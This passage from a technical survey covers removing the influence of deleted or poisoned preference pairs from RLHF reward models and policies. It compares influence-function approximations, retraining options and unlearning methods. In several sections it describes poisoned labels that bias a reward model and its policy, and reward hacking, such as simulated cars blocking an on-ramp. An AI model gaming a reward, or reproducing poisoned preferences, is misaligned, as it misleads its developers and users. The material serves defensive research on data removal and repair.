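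When each response counts as a single step, the KL penalty gives the ideal policy exactly one best set of probabilities for each prompt. The best network parameters θ are not guaranteed to be unique, because many settings can produce the same probabilities. This makes J_θθ singular unless one adds damping.

I − M can lack an inverse even when each model behaves well on its own. Gauthier and colleagues analyse an idealized loop with a linear reward model, honest feedback and a policy that always gives its exact best response. They prove that every later policy stays on the line set by the reward model's initial weights, and that the loop settles on a response worse than the best one. Preference data that had tilted those initial weights would therefore fix the direction of every later policy, however much honest feedback came afterwards. Each initial direction has its own end point, so a change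 in direction stays the same size after each pass through the loop. Feedback strength is therefore exactly 1 in those directions, and the removal formula has no solution.

Their simulations suggest that a loop is less likely to get stuck when the reward model is wider or is trained on all past samples. Standard training ended far from the best response when the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units, and widening the layers to 256 largely solved the problem. Keeping the most recent 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample since the start let the policy get close to the best response. Old comparisons don't change with the current policy, so fitting the reward model to all of them should weaken the feedback between the two models. However, keeping every sample would also keep any bad pairs from the early rounds in the log.

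Real training loops often stop well short of convergence. In the Llama experiment, each model took one optimizer step for every four prompts, so neither was close to a best response to the other. In Meta's loop, the users, prompts and reference policy kept changing. For such systems, a formula for the converged state gives at most a rough idea of where influence is heading.

The nearest test against retraining comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator receives the real images, much as only the reward model receives the labels. Terashita, Ohashi and Hara (2025), in *Data Cleansing for GANs*, derived a formula for the settled state that is equivalent to the one above once the two models' equations are combined. They left out 100 randomly chosen examples one at a time,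 retrained, and compared the predicted ranking of effects with the real one. The predicted ranking was accurate for a tiny GAN that satisfies the assumptions, if training ran long enough. For a deep network that generated handwritten digits, it was significantly better than a random ranking only for runs of 100, 200 and 500 steps.

Terashita and colleagues also tried removing the examples that looked most harmful. The generator improved when they chose examples by their effect on the quality of the generated images, but mostly did not when they chose them by their effect on the discriminator's loss. If the same holds for preference data, a developer looking for harmful pairs should rank them by their effect on the policy, since ranking them by their effect on the reward model's loss could select the wrong ones.

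In a GAN, one model maximizes a shared objective and the other minimizes it. When each is at a proper optimum, the eigenvalues of M cannot be positive, so feedback between the models only dampens the effect of a deletion. In RLHF, feedback between the reward model and the policy can also amplify the effect, and the GAN experiments did not test that case.

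## Computing implicit gradients for large models

The removal formulas for one-pass training and for the joint loop both multiply gradients by inverse Hessians. The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. Min and colleagues trained their Llama-3-8B reward models through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay fixed, so they trained only 42 million parameters. Even for those parameters alone, the Hessian would fill about 7 petabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of p³ operations.

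But the formulas need only the product of the inverse and one particular vector, which is much easier to approximate. Software can multiply H by any vector without storing H, by differentiating the gradient a second time. One such Hessian-vector product costs a few times as much as an ordinary gradient. For the reward model, estimating a deletion then means finding the x that solves

(H + λI)x = ∇ℓ_S,

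where λ is the damping. Because ∇ℓ_S is a single summed gradient, a developer solves this equation once, however many pairs S contains.

### Approximating the product

Conjugate gradient solves the equation by minimizing ½xᵀ(H + λI)x − xᵀ∇ℓ_S. It starts at x = 0 and moves along ∇ℓ_S. After each step, it computes the remaining error and chooses a new direction that does not undo the progress along earlier ones. Each step requires one Hessian-vector product. The method would reach the exact answer within p steps, but developers stop far sooner, usually before the solution is accurate in directions with little curvature. The method requires every curvature to be positive after damping. In the small neural reward model that Gauthier and colleagues examined, the lowest curvature was −10.2, so the damping would have had to exceed 10.2.

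The Neumann series builds the same product from repeated multiplication. If the developer scales H so that its curvatures lie between 0 and 2, then

H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

Each additional term requires one Hessian-vector product, and the developer stops after K terms. LiSSA, a common version, estimates each term from a random sample of the training data. In a direction with curvature h, K terms recover a fraction 1 − (1 − h)^K of the exact solution, so truncation mostly affects directions with low curvature. Negative curvature makes the series diverge.

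Gradient similarity replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. The estimated influence of a pair is then the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the quantity the developer is measuring. TracIn sums these dot products over snapshots saved during training. It requires one gradient per example per snapshot, and its main error is to treat every parameter direction as equally well constrained. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) adapts TracIn to PPO to avoid retraining and Hessian inversion. It scores the policy's training episodes, so it does not trace influence back to preference pairs.

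To see how these errors differ, suppose a model has two parameters. Many comparisons constrain the first, which has a curvature of 1, and few constrain the second, which has a curvature of 0.01. The gradient of the removed pairs is 1 for both.

| Method | Change in well-constrained parameter | Change in poorly constrained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no damping | 1 | 100 |
| Exact, damping of 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |
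| Conjugate gradient, one step | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Conjugate gradient, two steps | 1 | 100 |
| Neumann series, 10 terms | 1 | 9.6 |
| Neumann series, 100 terms | 1 | 63 |
| Gradient similarity | 1 | 1 |

The approximations are mostly accurate for the first parameter but badly underestimate the second. In a reward model, the second parameter corresponds to a topic with few comparisons.

Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored curvature (EK-FAC) instead approximates the matrix in a form that is easy to invert. Bao and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these two as independent, so it can approximate the block by combining two much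 smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. It finds the eigenvectors of both matrices and uses the actual gradients to measure the curvature along each combined direction. To multiply a vector by the inverse, it rotates the vector into these directions, divides by the measured curvature plus damping, and rotates back.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have 281 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers, three times as many as the layer has weights. Its main errors come from ignoring interactions between layers and from assuming independence. The approximation is even less accurate for preference pairs, because a pair's gradient is the difference between two responses' gradients, each summed over many tokens, so it is not a single outer product.

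Bao and colleagues compared these methods on a small language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters. They used each method to rank 500 training passages by their influence on each of ten test passages.

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradient | Setup time | Time per test passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
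| Gradient similarity | 0.22 | none | 6 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 4 seconds |

EK-FAC offered the best balance of speed and accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against conjugate gradient rather than retraining to save computation, so a method could match the reference perfectly and still mispredict the effect of retraining.

Min and colleagues used another approximation, DataInf, which computes a separate inverse for each example's curvature, because these inverses are easy to write down, and then averages them. The result can differ greatly from the correct inverse, which is the inverse of the average curvature. With damping of 0.1 and two examples that contribute curvatures of 0 and 2, the correct inverse is 1/1.1 = 0.91, while DataInf gives 5.2. Min and colleagues also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took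 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

### Avoiding the inverse

Penalty methods train both models at once and charge for any shortfall in the policy. In the notation used for the joint loop, the value penalty of Shen and colleagues gives the problem

minimize L(φ, θ) + c · [max over θ′ of J(θ′, φ) − J(θ, φ)].

For single-step responses, the gradient of the bracket with respect to φ is the average of ∇r over the best policy's responses minus its average over the current policy's responses. Computing this requires no second derivatives, but each iteration requires more reinforcement learning to find an approximately optimal policy for the current reward model. Shen and colleagues prove that keeping the shortfall below δ requires a weight c proportional to 1/δ, and the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to c.

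To delete S with this method, a developer could drop it from L and continue training from the existing models. The gradient implies that the penalty would at first work against the correction. While the policy still reflects the removed pairs, reducing the penalty means raising the scores of responses the old policy generates relative to those a corrected policy would generate. This effect fades only as the policy gets closer to the corrected one.

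Unrolling differentiates through the training steps themselves. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, contrast it with implicit differentiation, which solves a linear system at the end point. If each step moves φ by −η times the gradient, the estimated effect d of deleting S develops as

d_(t+1) = (I − ηH_t)d_t + η∇ℓ_S.

Near an optimum, where H and ∇ℓ_S hardly change, K steps of this recursion give the first K terms of a Neumann series. The truncated series therefore estimates the effect of K more steps of gradient descent without S, which can leave the model far from the one retraining would produce.

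Unrolling does not assume that training has converged, so it suits models whose developers stopped training early. But it has to store or recompute every intermediate state, which limits the number of steps it can cover. Bao and colleagues mention SOURCE, which approximates unrolling and, in its developers' tests, outperformed influence functions on the language models BERT and GPT-2. They could not compare their own method with SOURCE because SOURCE's code was unavailable.

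A third approach avoids Shen and colleagues' objection to implicit gradients by using the known form of the best policy. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, show that entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for varying its actions, makes the best policy unique and differentiable even though the objective is not convex. That policy depends on the long-run value of each state, and these values solve a fixed-point equation. Differentiating that equation gives the policy's response to the reward without using the policy's Hessian.

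For single-step responses, the result reduces to the earlier formula for dπ/dφ. If ℓ is the loss on a comparison of two responses y_1 and y_2 sampled from the policy, the full derivative of the reward model's objective, or hypergradient, is

E[∇ℓ] + (1/β) E[ℓ · Σ_i (∇r(x, y_i) − E_π∇r)].

A developer can estimate both averages from samples. In the joint removal formula, these averages replace the half of the feedback that contains the policy's inverse Hessian, but the reward model's inverse Hessian remains. The proofs also assume a finite set of states and actions and a policy that can assign any probabilities to actions, which a network only approximates.

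Yang and colleagues tested the hypergradient on Atari games and simulated robots, using 3,000 compared pairs of action sequences. On the game BeamRider, training with it produced an average score of 8,460, against 6,125 for training that alternates between the reward model and the policy, though results varied widely over five runs. Its reward model predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly, compared with about 85% under alternating training. They explain that the hypergradient also searches for rewards that lead to better policies. Correcting a pair this way would therefore target a different counterfactual from the one that ordinary retraining produces.

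### Sampling noise in the policy

The reward model's loss is a sum over stored pairs, so a developer with enough computing power can calculate its gradient and Hessian-vector products over the whole dataset, without sampling. The policy's objective is an average over all the responses the policy might write, so developers have to estimate it from samples. Benechehab and colleagues note that policy gradients are traditionally considered unbiased but noisy, especially for long sequences of actions.

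Quadrupling the number of samples only halves the noise. As in the two-response example, a batch may also contain none of the rare responses that a deletion should bring back. The estimated effect of the deletion would then be zero.

Inverting a noisy curvature estimate also adds bias. For example, if the true curvature is 1 and the estimates are 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, the estimates average to 1, but their inverses, 2 and 0.67, average to 1.33. Yang and colleagues' method avoids this inversion but still needs many samples. By their bound, reducing the average squared hypergradient tenfold takes about 3,000 times as many samples.

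The policy changes during training, and so do its responses. Liu and colleagues, who developed RL-IF, point out that most attribution methods assume a fixed training distribution. An earlier method for PPO measured influence only relative to a nearby checkpoint, within one fixed batch of responses. In iterated training, sampling noise also affects the reward model, because any estimate of how the policy changes later comparisons depends on sampled responses.

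### Tests on preference data

Min and colleagues' study of labeller bias is the most detailed test of influence functions on reward models. The influence scores ranked a randomly chosen flipped pair above an unflipped one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy. The best of the other scoring methods reached 62% and 59%. In the original dataset, annotators found 13 mislabelled pairs in a random 100, against 47 in the 100 most suspected of length bias. For sycophancy the counts were 55 and 33.

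In the length experiment, they also trained a new reward model after reversing the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores, and measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Training labels | Accuracy where people preferred the shorter response | Accuracy where people preferred the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| With the planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Worst 3.28% of pairs reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% |
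| Worst 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Worst 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Reversing as many labels as the researchers had flipped brought the reward model close to the one trained on the original labels, and reversing more overshot it. This shows that the scores can help repair a reward model. The experiment does not test a removal estimate, because the researchers reversed labels instead of deleting pairs and did not compare the predicted change with the actual one. The baseline is also weak, since even the reward model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time across the two validation sets, weighted by size, which is no better than guessing.

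In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, without the posts being summarized. They used conjugate gradient on the adapter weights to estimate each pair's effect on 100 validation pairs, then removed the most harmful pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint. Removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

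Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also removed the pairs that seemed most helpful. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. Gradient similarity, the simpler method, was therefore better at finding the pairs the model depended on. The two methods largely agreed on the most harmful pairs but hardly at all on the most helpful. They tested these rankings directly by retraining, but did not report whether the predicted size of each change was right.

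Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Stereotypical bias rose by 150% and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25%, averaged over the models and over PPO and DPO. They then used DataInf to score how much each training example had contributed to such changes in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and DPO.

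For PPO, Li and colleagues computed influence only on the reward model, saying they could not attribute the reinforcement learning stage directly. The scores therefore measure how labels affect rewards, but not how rewards affect the policy. They also divided every score by the largest one in its set, which discards the absolute size of the effect. They used influence functions to avoid retraining, and checked the scores against benchmark trends, which they matched, and human intuition about selected examples, which mostly agreed. These checks are much weaker evidence than a comparison with a retrained model.

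### Removing a coordinated group

In the two-response example, the influence function underestimated the effect of deleting all 50 poisoned labels because its Hessian still included their curvature. More generally, if the removed pairs supply a fraction f of the curvature in some direction, the influence estimate along that direction is 1 − f times the Newton estimate.

Suppose S is 5% of the dataset. If its pairs are chosen at random, f is about 0.05 in most directions and the influence estimate is about 5% below the Newton estimate. If all the pairs concern one company and supply 90% of the curvature on that topic, the influence estimate is a tenth of the Newton estimate. Koh and colleagues found strong correlations for groups, which they attribute to particular properties of real datasets.

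Coordination also makes the pairs harder to find. A method that scores pairs individually estimates the effect of removing just one, which may be very small because the others would keep the reward scores about the same.

With conjugate gradient, the Newton correction is easy to compute because the developer can leave S out of the Hessian-vector products. With EK-FAC, the developer would have to recompute the curvature for each removed set, which took more than an hour even for Bao and colleagues' small model. When f is close to 1, neither method is reliable, because the remaining comparisons barely constrain the scores and the damping largely determines the result. Damping penalizes moving away from the current, contaminated weights, whereas retraining would start from weights that S had never influenced.

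### Finding harmful pairs and estimating their removal

A search for harmful pairs needs only a good ranking, while a removal estimate must also get the size of the effect right. The search also depends on what the developer counts as harm. When Min and colleagues measured harm on comparisons where people had preferred the longer response, their method ranked a flipped pair as more harmful than an unflipped one only 20% of the time. Removal doesn't depend on that choice, because once S is fixed, the counterfactual pair is the same whichever behaviour the developer wants to improve.

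A ranking that is useful for review can still be a poor deletion list. To catch 80% of the flipped labels in the length experiment, Min and colleagues' detector would also have flagged about a third of the unflipped ones. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, that is about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others, so deleting every flagged pair would remove about six unflipped pairs for each flipped one.

A developer who already knows S may not need an influence estimate for the reward model. Min and colleagues trained their reward model on a single GPU. At that scale, a developer can refit the model without S and measure the change in its scores directly. Influence estimates could save more work on the policy, which usually takes more compute to train, but sampling noise makes them less reliable there.

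## Correcting only the reward model

After deleting the removed set and refitting the reward model, a developer must still decide what to do with the policy. They can leave it unchanged, train it further on the corrected scores, or discard it and train a new policy from the starting model.

### Leaving the policy alone

In the two-response example, the old policy still picks A once in 17 responses. The correction can still affect what users see if the developer runs the reward model after deployment to choose among several responses to each prompt. Sixteen responses from the old policy have a 62% chance of including at least one A. With 73 responses, the chance is 98.8%, the same as under the counterfactual policy.

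*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses response coverage to measure how easily a policy produces a best response. For one prompt, this is 1 divided by the probability of a best response, so lower is better. It is 2 for the reference policy in the example and 17 for the corrupted one. With β at 0.1, the corrupted policy's coverage would be 1,025, and 73 responses would include an A only 7% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean reward model had the same limitation with heavily poisoned policies.

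### A reference policy that carries the old labels

Further training can take less compute than starting again. For instance, the explainable RLHF method of Liu and colleagues fine-tunes the existing policy after unlearning in the reward model. The best policy under the corrected reward depends on the reference policy in the KL penalty. If the original reference is kept, the best policy is the counterfactual policy, wherever training starts. But developers commonly use the starting model as the reference, which here is the corrupted policy.

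The corrupted policy's odds of picking A are 1 to 16, and the corrected reward multiplies them by 81. The new optimum therefore picks A with probability 81/97, or 0.835, instead of 81/82, or 0.988. Substituting the old policy into the formula for the optimal policy shows where the difference comes from:

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + [r_old(x, y) + r_new(x, y)] / β − a constant for each prompt.

The old reward remains in full, including everything the removed labels contributed. The policy recovers as far as it does only because the honest labels now count twice, once in each reward. If honest labellers have a weaker preference, counting their labels twice may not be enough. The table shows results for different splits of 40 honest labels between A and B, keeping the 50 poisoned labels for B and β at 0.25.

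| Probability of picking A | Honest labels 30 to 10 | 25 to 15 | 20 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, trained on all the labels | 5.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Corrected reward, old policy as reference | 83.5% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Training repeated with the result as the new reference | 99.8% | 56.6% | 0.7% |
| Counterfactual policy | 98.8% | 88.5% | 50% |

Repeating the training doesn't converge on the policy that would have resulted without the removed data. In the first column, it overshoots. In the last column, the corrected reward model scores A and B equally, so further training on its scores wouldn't undo the effect of the poisoned labels. A developer testing for bad behaviour would probably miss this, because both responses are acceptable.

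Some developers also change the reference in the middle of a run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resetting the reference policy and the optimizer's state when scores on a coding benchmark dropped suddenly or the KL divergence spiked. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that such resets improved RLHF on a summarization task. They argue that the resets steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. A developer who wants a clean reference therefore has to check both which model the run started from and when the last reset happened.

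Ackermann and colleagues also note that some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty when the rewards come from fixed rules. Even without this explicit tie to the old policy, training may keep the new policy close to it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use with no KL penalty, rewarding only success. Reinforcement learning still moved the models much less from their starting points than supervised fine-tuning did. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that of all the policies that solve the task, policy gradients converge to the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

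They present staying close to the old policy as an advantage because the model retains more of its earlier knowledge, but it is a drawback for removal. Suppose the removed labels favoured one of two equally good answers, and the old policy gives those answers 18% and 2% of the time and a bad answer 80% of the time. The closest policy that never gives the bad answer gives the good ones 90% and 10% of the time. If the reference policy gave the two good answers equally often, a policy trained without the removed labels would give each 50% of the time.

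### Good responses that the old policy rarely writes

Keeping the original reference gives training the right target, but a corrupted policy may take a very long time to get there. Let p be the probability of A and u its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With the original reference, which gives each response one half, the slope of the policy's objective is

dJ/du = p(1 − p)(g − βu),

where g is the corrected reward gap of 1.10. At the corrupted policy, βu equals −0.69 for any β, so the last bracket is always 1.79. The factor p(1 − p) is what changes.

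| β | Old policy's probability of A | Slope at the old policy | Slope at the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.099 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0017 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001% | 0.0000017 | 0.27 |

The policy trained with β at 0.1 would need more than 40 times as many updates as the one trained with β at 0.25 to get back to 50%, assuming exact gradients and small steps of the same size. Sampling slows real training further, since many batches would contain no A.

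With more than two responses, training can also move toward an inferior response first. Each response's logit (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability) changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that initially gives them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The second-best response is five times as common as the best, so its logit at first rises more than four times as fast. Ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 updates to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a worse case, in which a policy spent about 8 million updates near an inferior response.

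Mei and Osband propose giving less weight to rare responses that score below average. They prove that this speeds up the escape when each response has its own parameter. They give a counterexample in which it fails because different situations share parameters, as they do in any language model. However, a small image-classifying network recovered faster with their method.

A policy doesn't have to be nearly certain of one response for this problem to arise. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient of the expected reward for a prompt is at most

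6 · L · γ · s^(2/3),

where L is the response length in tokens, γ bounds how strongly the network's outputs depend on its weights, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses. If a policy flatters in a thousand different wordings that all score equally badly, s is close to zero and so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues name reversing an existing behaviour as a case where this is likely.

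In their experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two small, old models, raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied output didn't solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on good answers helped. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. A developer could try this before training on the corrected reward, using answers that the removed set did not influence.

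A policy can lose good responses even when they are common at the start of training. Huang and colleagues construct a task in which the best response initially has a probability of at least one in six. The basic policy gradient algorithm steadily raises the average reward but reduces that probability almost to zero, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best response likely. They show that repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy does help, which gives a developer who wants the highest-scoring policy a good reason to use resets. However, resets also move the optimum away from the counterfactual.

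The closest experimental comparison of further training with a fresh start is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They trained a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. In each round they collected new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, refitted a smaller reward model from its initial checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

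The larger model's scores for the policy improved every round when each round started from the original fine-tuned model. When each round instead started from the previous policy, the policy exploited its reward model's errors again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been refitted on newer data. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

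Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. A corrupted reference is a less likely cause. They set β to 0.0001, so even a very large KL divergence of 200 would have reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The experiment is evidence that a better reward model can fail to repair an existing policy, although the fault was overoptimization rather than bad labels and nobody deleted any preference data.

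### Comparisons of responses that the old policy wrote

In iterated training, the corrected reward model may still carry some of the removed set's influence, because it learns from later comparisons of the corrupted policy's responses. This does little harm in the two-response example. If the developer draws 180 pairs from the corrupted policy, about 20 contain both A and B. Honest labellers prefer A in about 15 of those, which gives the right reward gap. The counterfactual policy would produce only about four pairs containing both responses, so the corrupted policy's log is more informative in this case.

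The harm comes from responses the policy no longer writes. Suppose people prefer a third response, C, to A, but the removed labels marked C down so heavily that the policy stopped writing it. If the removed set held the only comparisons involving C, its score after the deletion depends on how the reward model happens to generalize from the remaining labels. Further training is unlikely to expose a mistake in that score, because the old policy doesn't write C.

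Developers also reuse a policy's outputs to train later models. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training examples, and it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had retired the "Nerdy" personality and never launched GPT-5.5 with it, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. To address this, OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the effects of the reused outputs and the faulty reward can't be separated in this case. Pathak and Krishna separated the two effects in a controlled robot study and found that one habit levelled off at about 15% of its initial size because old corrections remained in the replay buffer.

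### Training a new policy on the corrected reward

Training a new policy avoids the corrupted weights, the corrupted reference and the shortage of good responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) does this for a different purpose. It trains a policy, refits the reward model, then goes back to the supervised fine-tuned model and trains a new policy from it on the same 20,000 prompts.

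A reward model developed alongside one policy may not work for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned reward models and training new, randomly initialized policies on them. They generated the labels from a known true reward, so they could score both the original policy and the new ones against it.

In one test, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,000 comparisons of short stretches of movement. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each reward model. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. They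 suggest that a well-trained policy fills the dataset with good movement, so the reward model learns little about the poor movement that a new policy starts with.

The other main test used a 20 by 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original policy had seldom visited the outer room, and the reward network sometimes scored cells there higher than any in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly from the learned reward, without trial and error, so the failures came from the reward model and not from poor training. When they averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

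They did not see the HalfCheetah pattern in a smaller, 10-by-10 grid. Longer training there eventually moved the learned reward further from the true reward on a standard distance measure, but the new policies did not perform worse.

Language models should be less prone to this problem, at least in one-pass training. A new policy starts from the model that wrote the compared responses, so its early outputs resemble the reward model's training data, whereas the early movements of a robot with a randomly initialized policy may not. Consistent with this, Wolf and colleagues found that policies restarted from the fine-tuned model did well even when the reward model had learned only from the latest round of comparisons, though they did better when it had learned from every round.

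Deleting comparisons can leave the kind of gap in the data that caused the failures in the two-room grid. If the removed set held most of the comparisons on one topic, a new policy may find responses on that topic that the refitted reward model badly overrates. In one-pass training, the counterfactual policy could also have found such responses, so this would be a flaw in the resulting policy but not a failure of removal.

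*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports better results. Its method starts with a reward function that a person wrote and got partly wrong. In the traffic-control example, the function rewards average speed, so the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the highway. The method learns a correction from preferences between the resulting policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, then adds the correction to the original reward.

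They then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies from scratch, with three random seeds for each of three simulated tasks. With the original number of training steps, the new policies were close to optimal in all three tasks. With longer training, the traffic policies performed about as well, the pandemic management policies improved, and the policies for giving insulin to a diabetic patient eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the method used during the repair.

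The study's comparisons always paired the current policy with a different one. This may have given the reward model the broader coverage that McKinney and colleagues found lacking, but that explanation is untested. The study repaired rewards by adding simulated preferences and deleted none, so it supports reusing a corrected reward model but doesn't show whether deleting preferences works.

### When a corrected reward model and a fresh start are enough

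Training a new policy on the corrected reward model removes the data exactly under four conditions. The developer must refit the reward model exactly, from initial weights that the removed set never influenced. An approximate correction leaves an error in the reward model's scores, and a small β magnifies that error in the policy.

The starting policy and the reference policy must also be clean. They aren't if the developer fine-tuned them on preferred responses from the removed pairs, or if the reference policy is an average that includes later checkpoints. The prompts for policy training must be the ones the developer would have used without the removed set. Reusing poisoned prompts, as Rando and Tramèr do, would violate this condition. No later data can depend on the removed set, which rules out comparisons of the corrupted policy's responses and fine-tuning examples taken from those responses.

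If all four conditions hold, the developer has run the original procedure without the removed set, which requires training the policy again in full. One-pass training can often meet the conditions. The latest round of a long loop often can too, because the starting model only has to predate the removed set. For example, if Meta had found a bad batch among the comparisons behind its fifteenth version, it could have gone back to the models and data from before that batch and repeated one round.

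## Correcting only the policy

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and train the unwanted behaviour out of the policy. This is usually much faster than repeating RLHF. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) reports that, in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, training away harmful outputs took about 2% as long as the full RLHF pipeline and resulted in a lower rate of harmful answers.

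### Three ways to change what the policy writes

Gradient ascent reverses supervised fine-tuning by lowering the log-probability of responses the developer wants the model to stop giving. The loss is log π(y|x), which has no lower limit. Training therefore keeps lowering a response's probability after it has become rare, and this can ruin the rest of the model's output.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the DPO loss without the preferred response. As Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, write it, the loss for an unwanted response is

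(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β), where ρ = π_θ(y|x) / π_0(y|x),

and π_0 is the policy before the correction. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log π(y|x) multiplied by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). That weight is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β at 1, the weight falls to 0.18 once the response is a tenth as likely as before. It never reaches zero, so NPO slows down but doesn't stop. *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that developers often add a loss on ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities.

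Fresh preference tuning uses new comparisons that rank a better response above the unwanted one. The developer runs DPO on these comparisons, starting from the existing policy. This also teaches the policy what to write instead.

None of these methods is designed to produce the counterfactual policy. In the two-response example, gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of B for as long as training continues. When honest labels favour A by 30 to 10, the counterfactual policy produces B 1.2% of the time, so a developer who nearly eliminates B ends up close to it. When honest labels split 20 to 20, the counterfactual policy produces B half the time, and neither loss provides a criterion for stopping there.

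Fresh preference tuning has a stopping point, but it is usually the wrong one. The new labels would have to favour A by six to one for the policy to reach the counterfactual when DPO uses the corrupted policy as its reference and β is 0.25. Honest labellers favour A by only three to one, so the policy stops at an 83.5% probability of choosing A, as it did when trained on the corrected reward with the same reference.

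### Comparisons and single responses

The developer also has to decide which outputs to train on. In their work on explainable RLHF, Liu and colleagues argue that preference pairs can't be unlearned directly from the policy, because the pairs are comparisons and the policy produces single responses. The policy's loss has no separate term for each pair, so unlearning has no term to reverse.

One possible substitute, training the policy against the preferred response in each removed pair, would make that response less likely, which is different from removing the label's effect. Suppose a user who withdraws consent had preferred a clear explanation to a muddled one. A policy trained without this user's data would still write clear explanations, because other users also prefer them. Training against the clear explanation would push the policy away from that result.

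The preferred response in a poisoned pair is probably bad, so making the policy less likely to generate it does little harm. This may not help much either, because the policy may never have generated that response. The policy learned a tendency that the reward model had generalized from many labels.

The developer can instead collect bad responses that the policy writes and train against those. This targets a behaviour and no longer uses the removed set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified set of data. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression.

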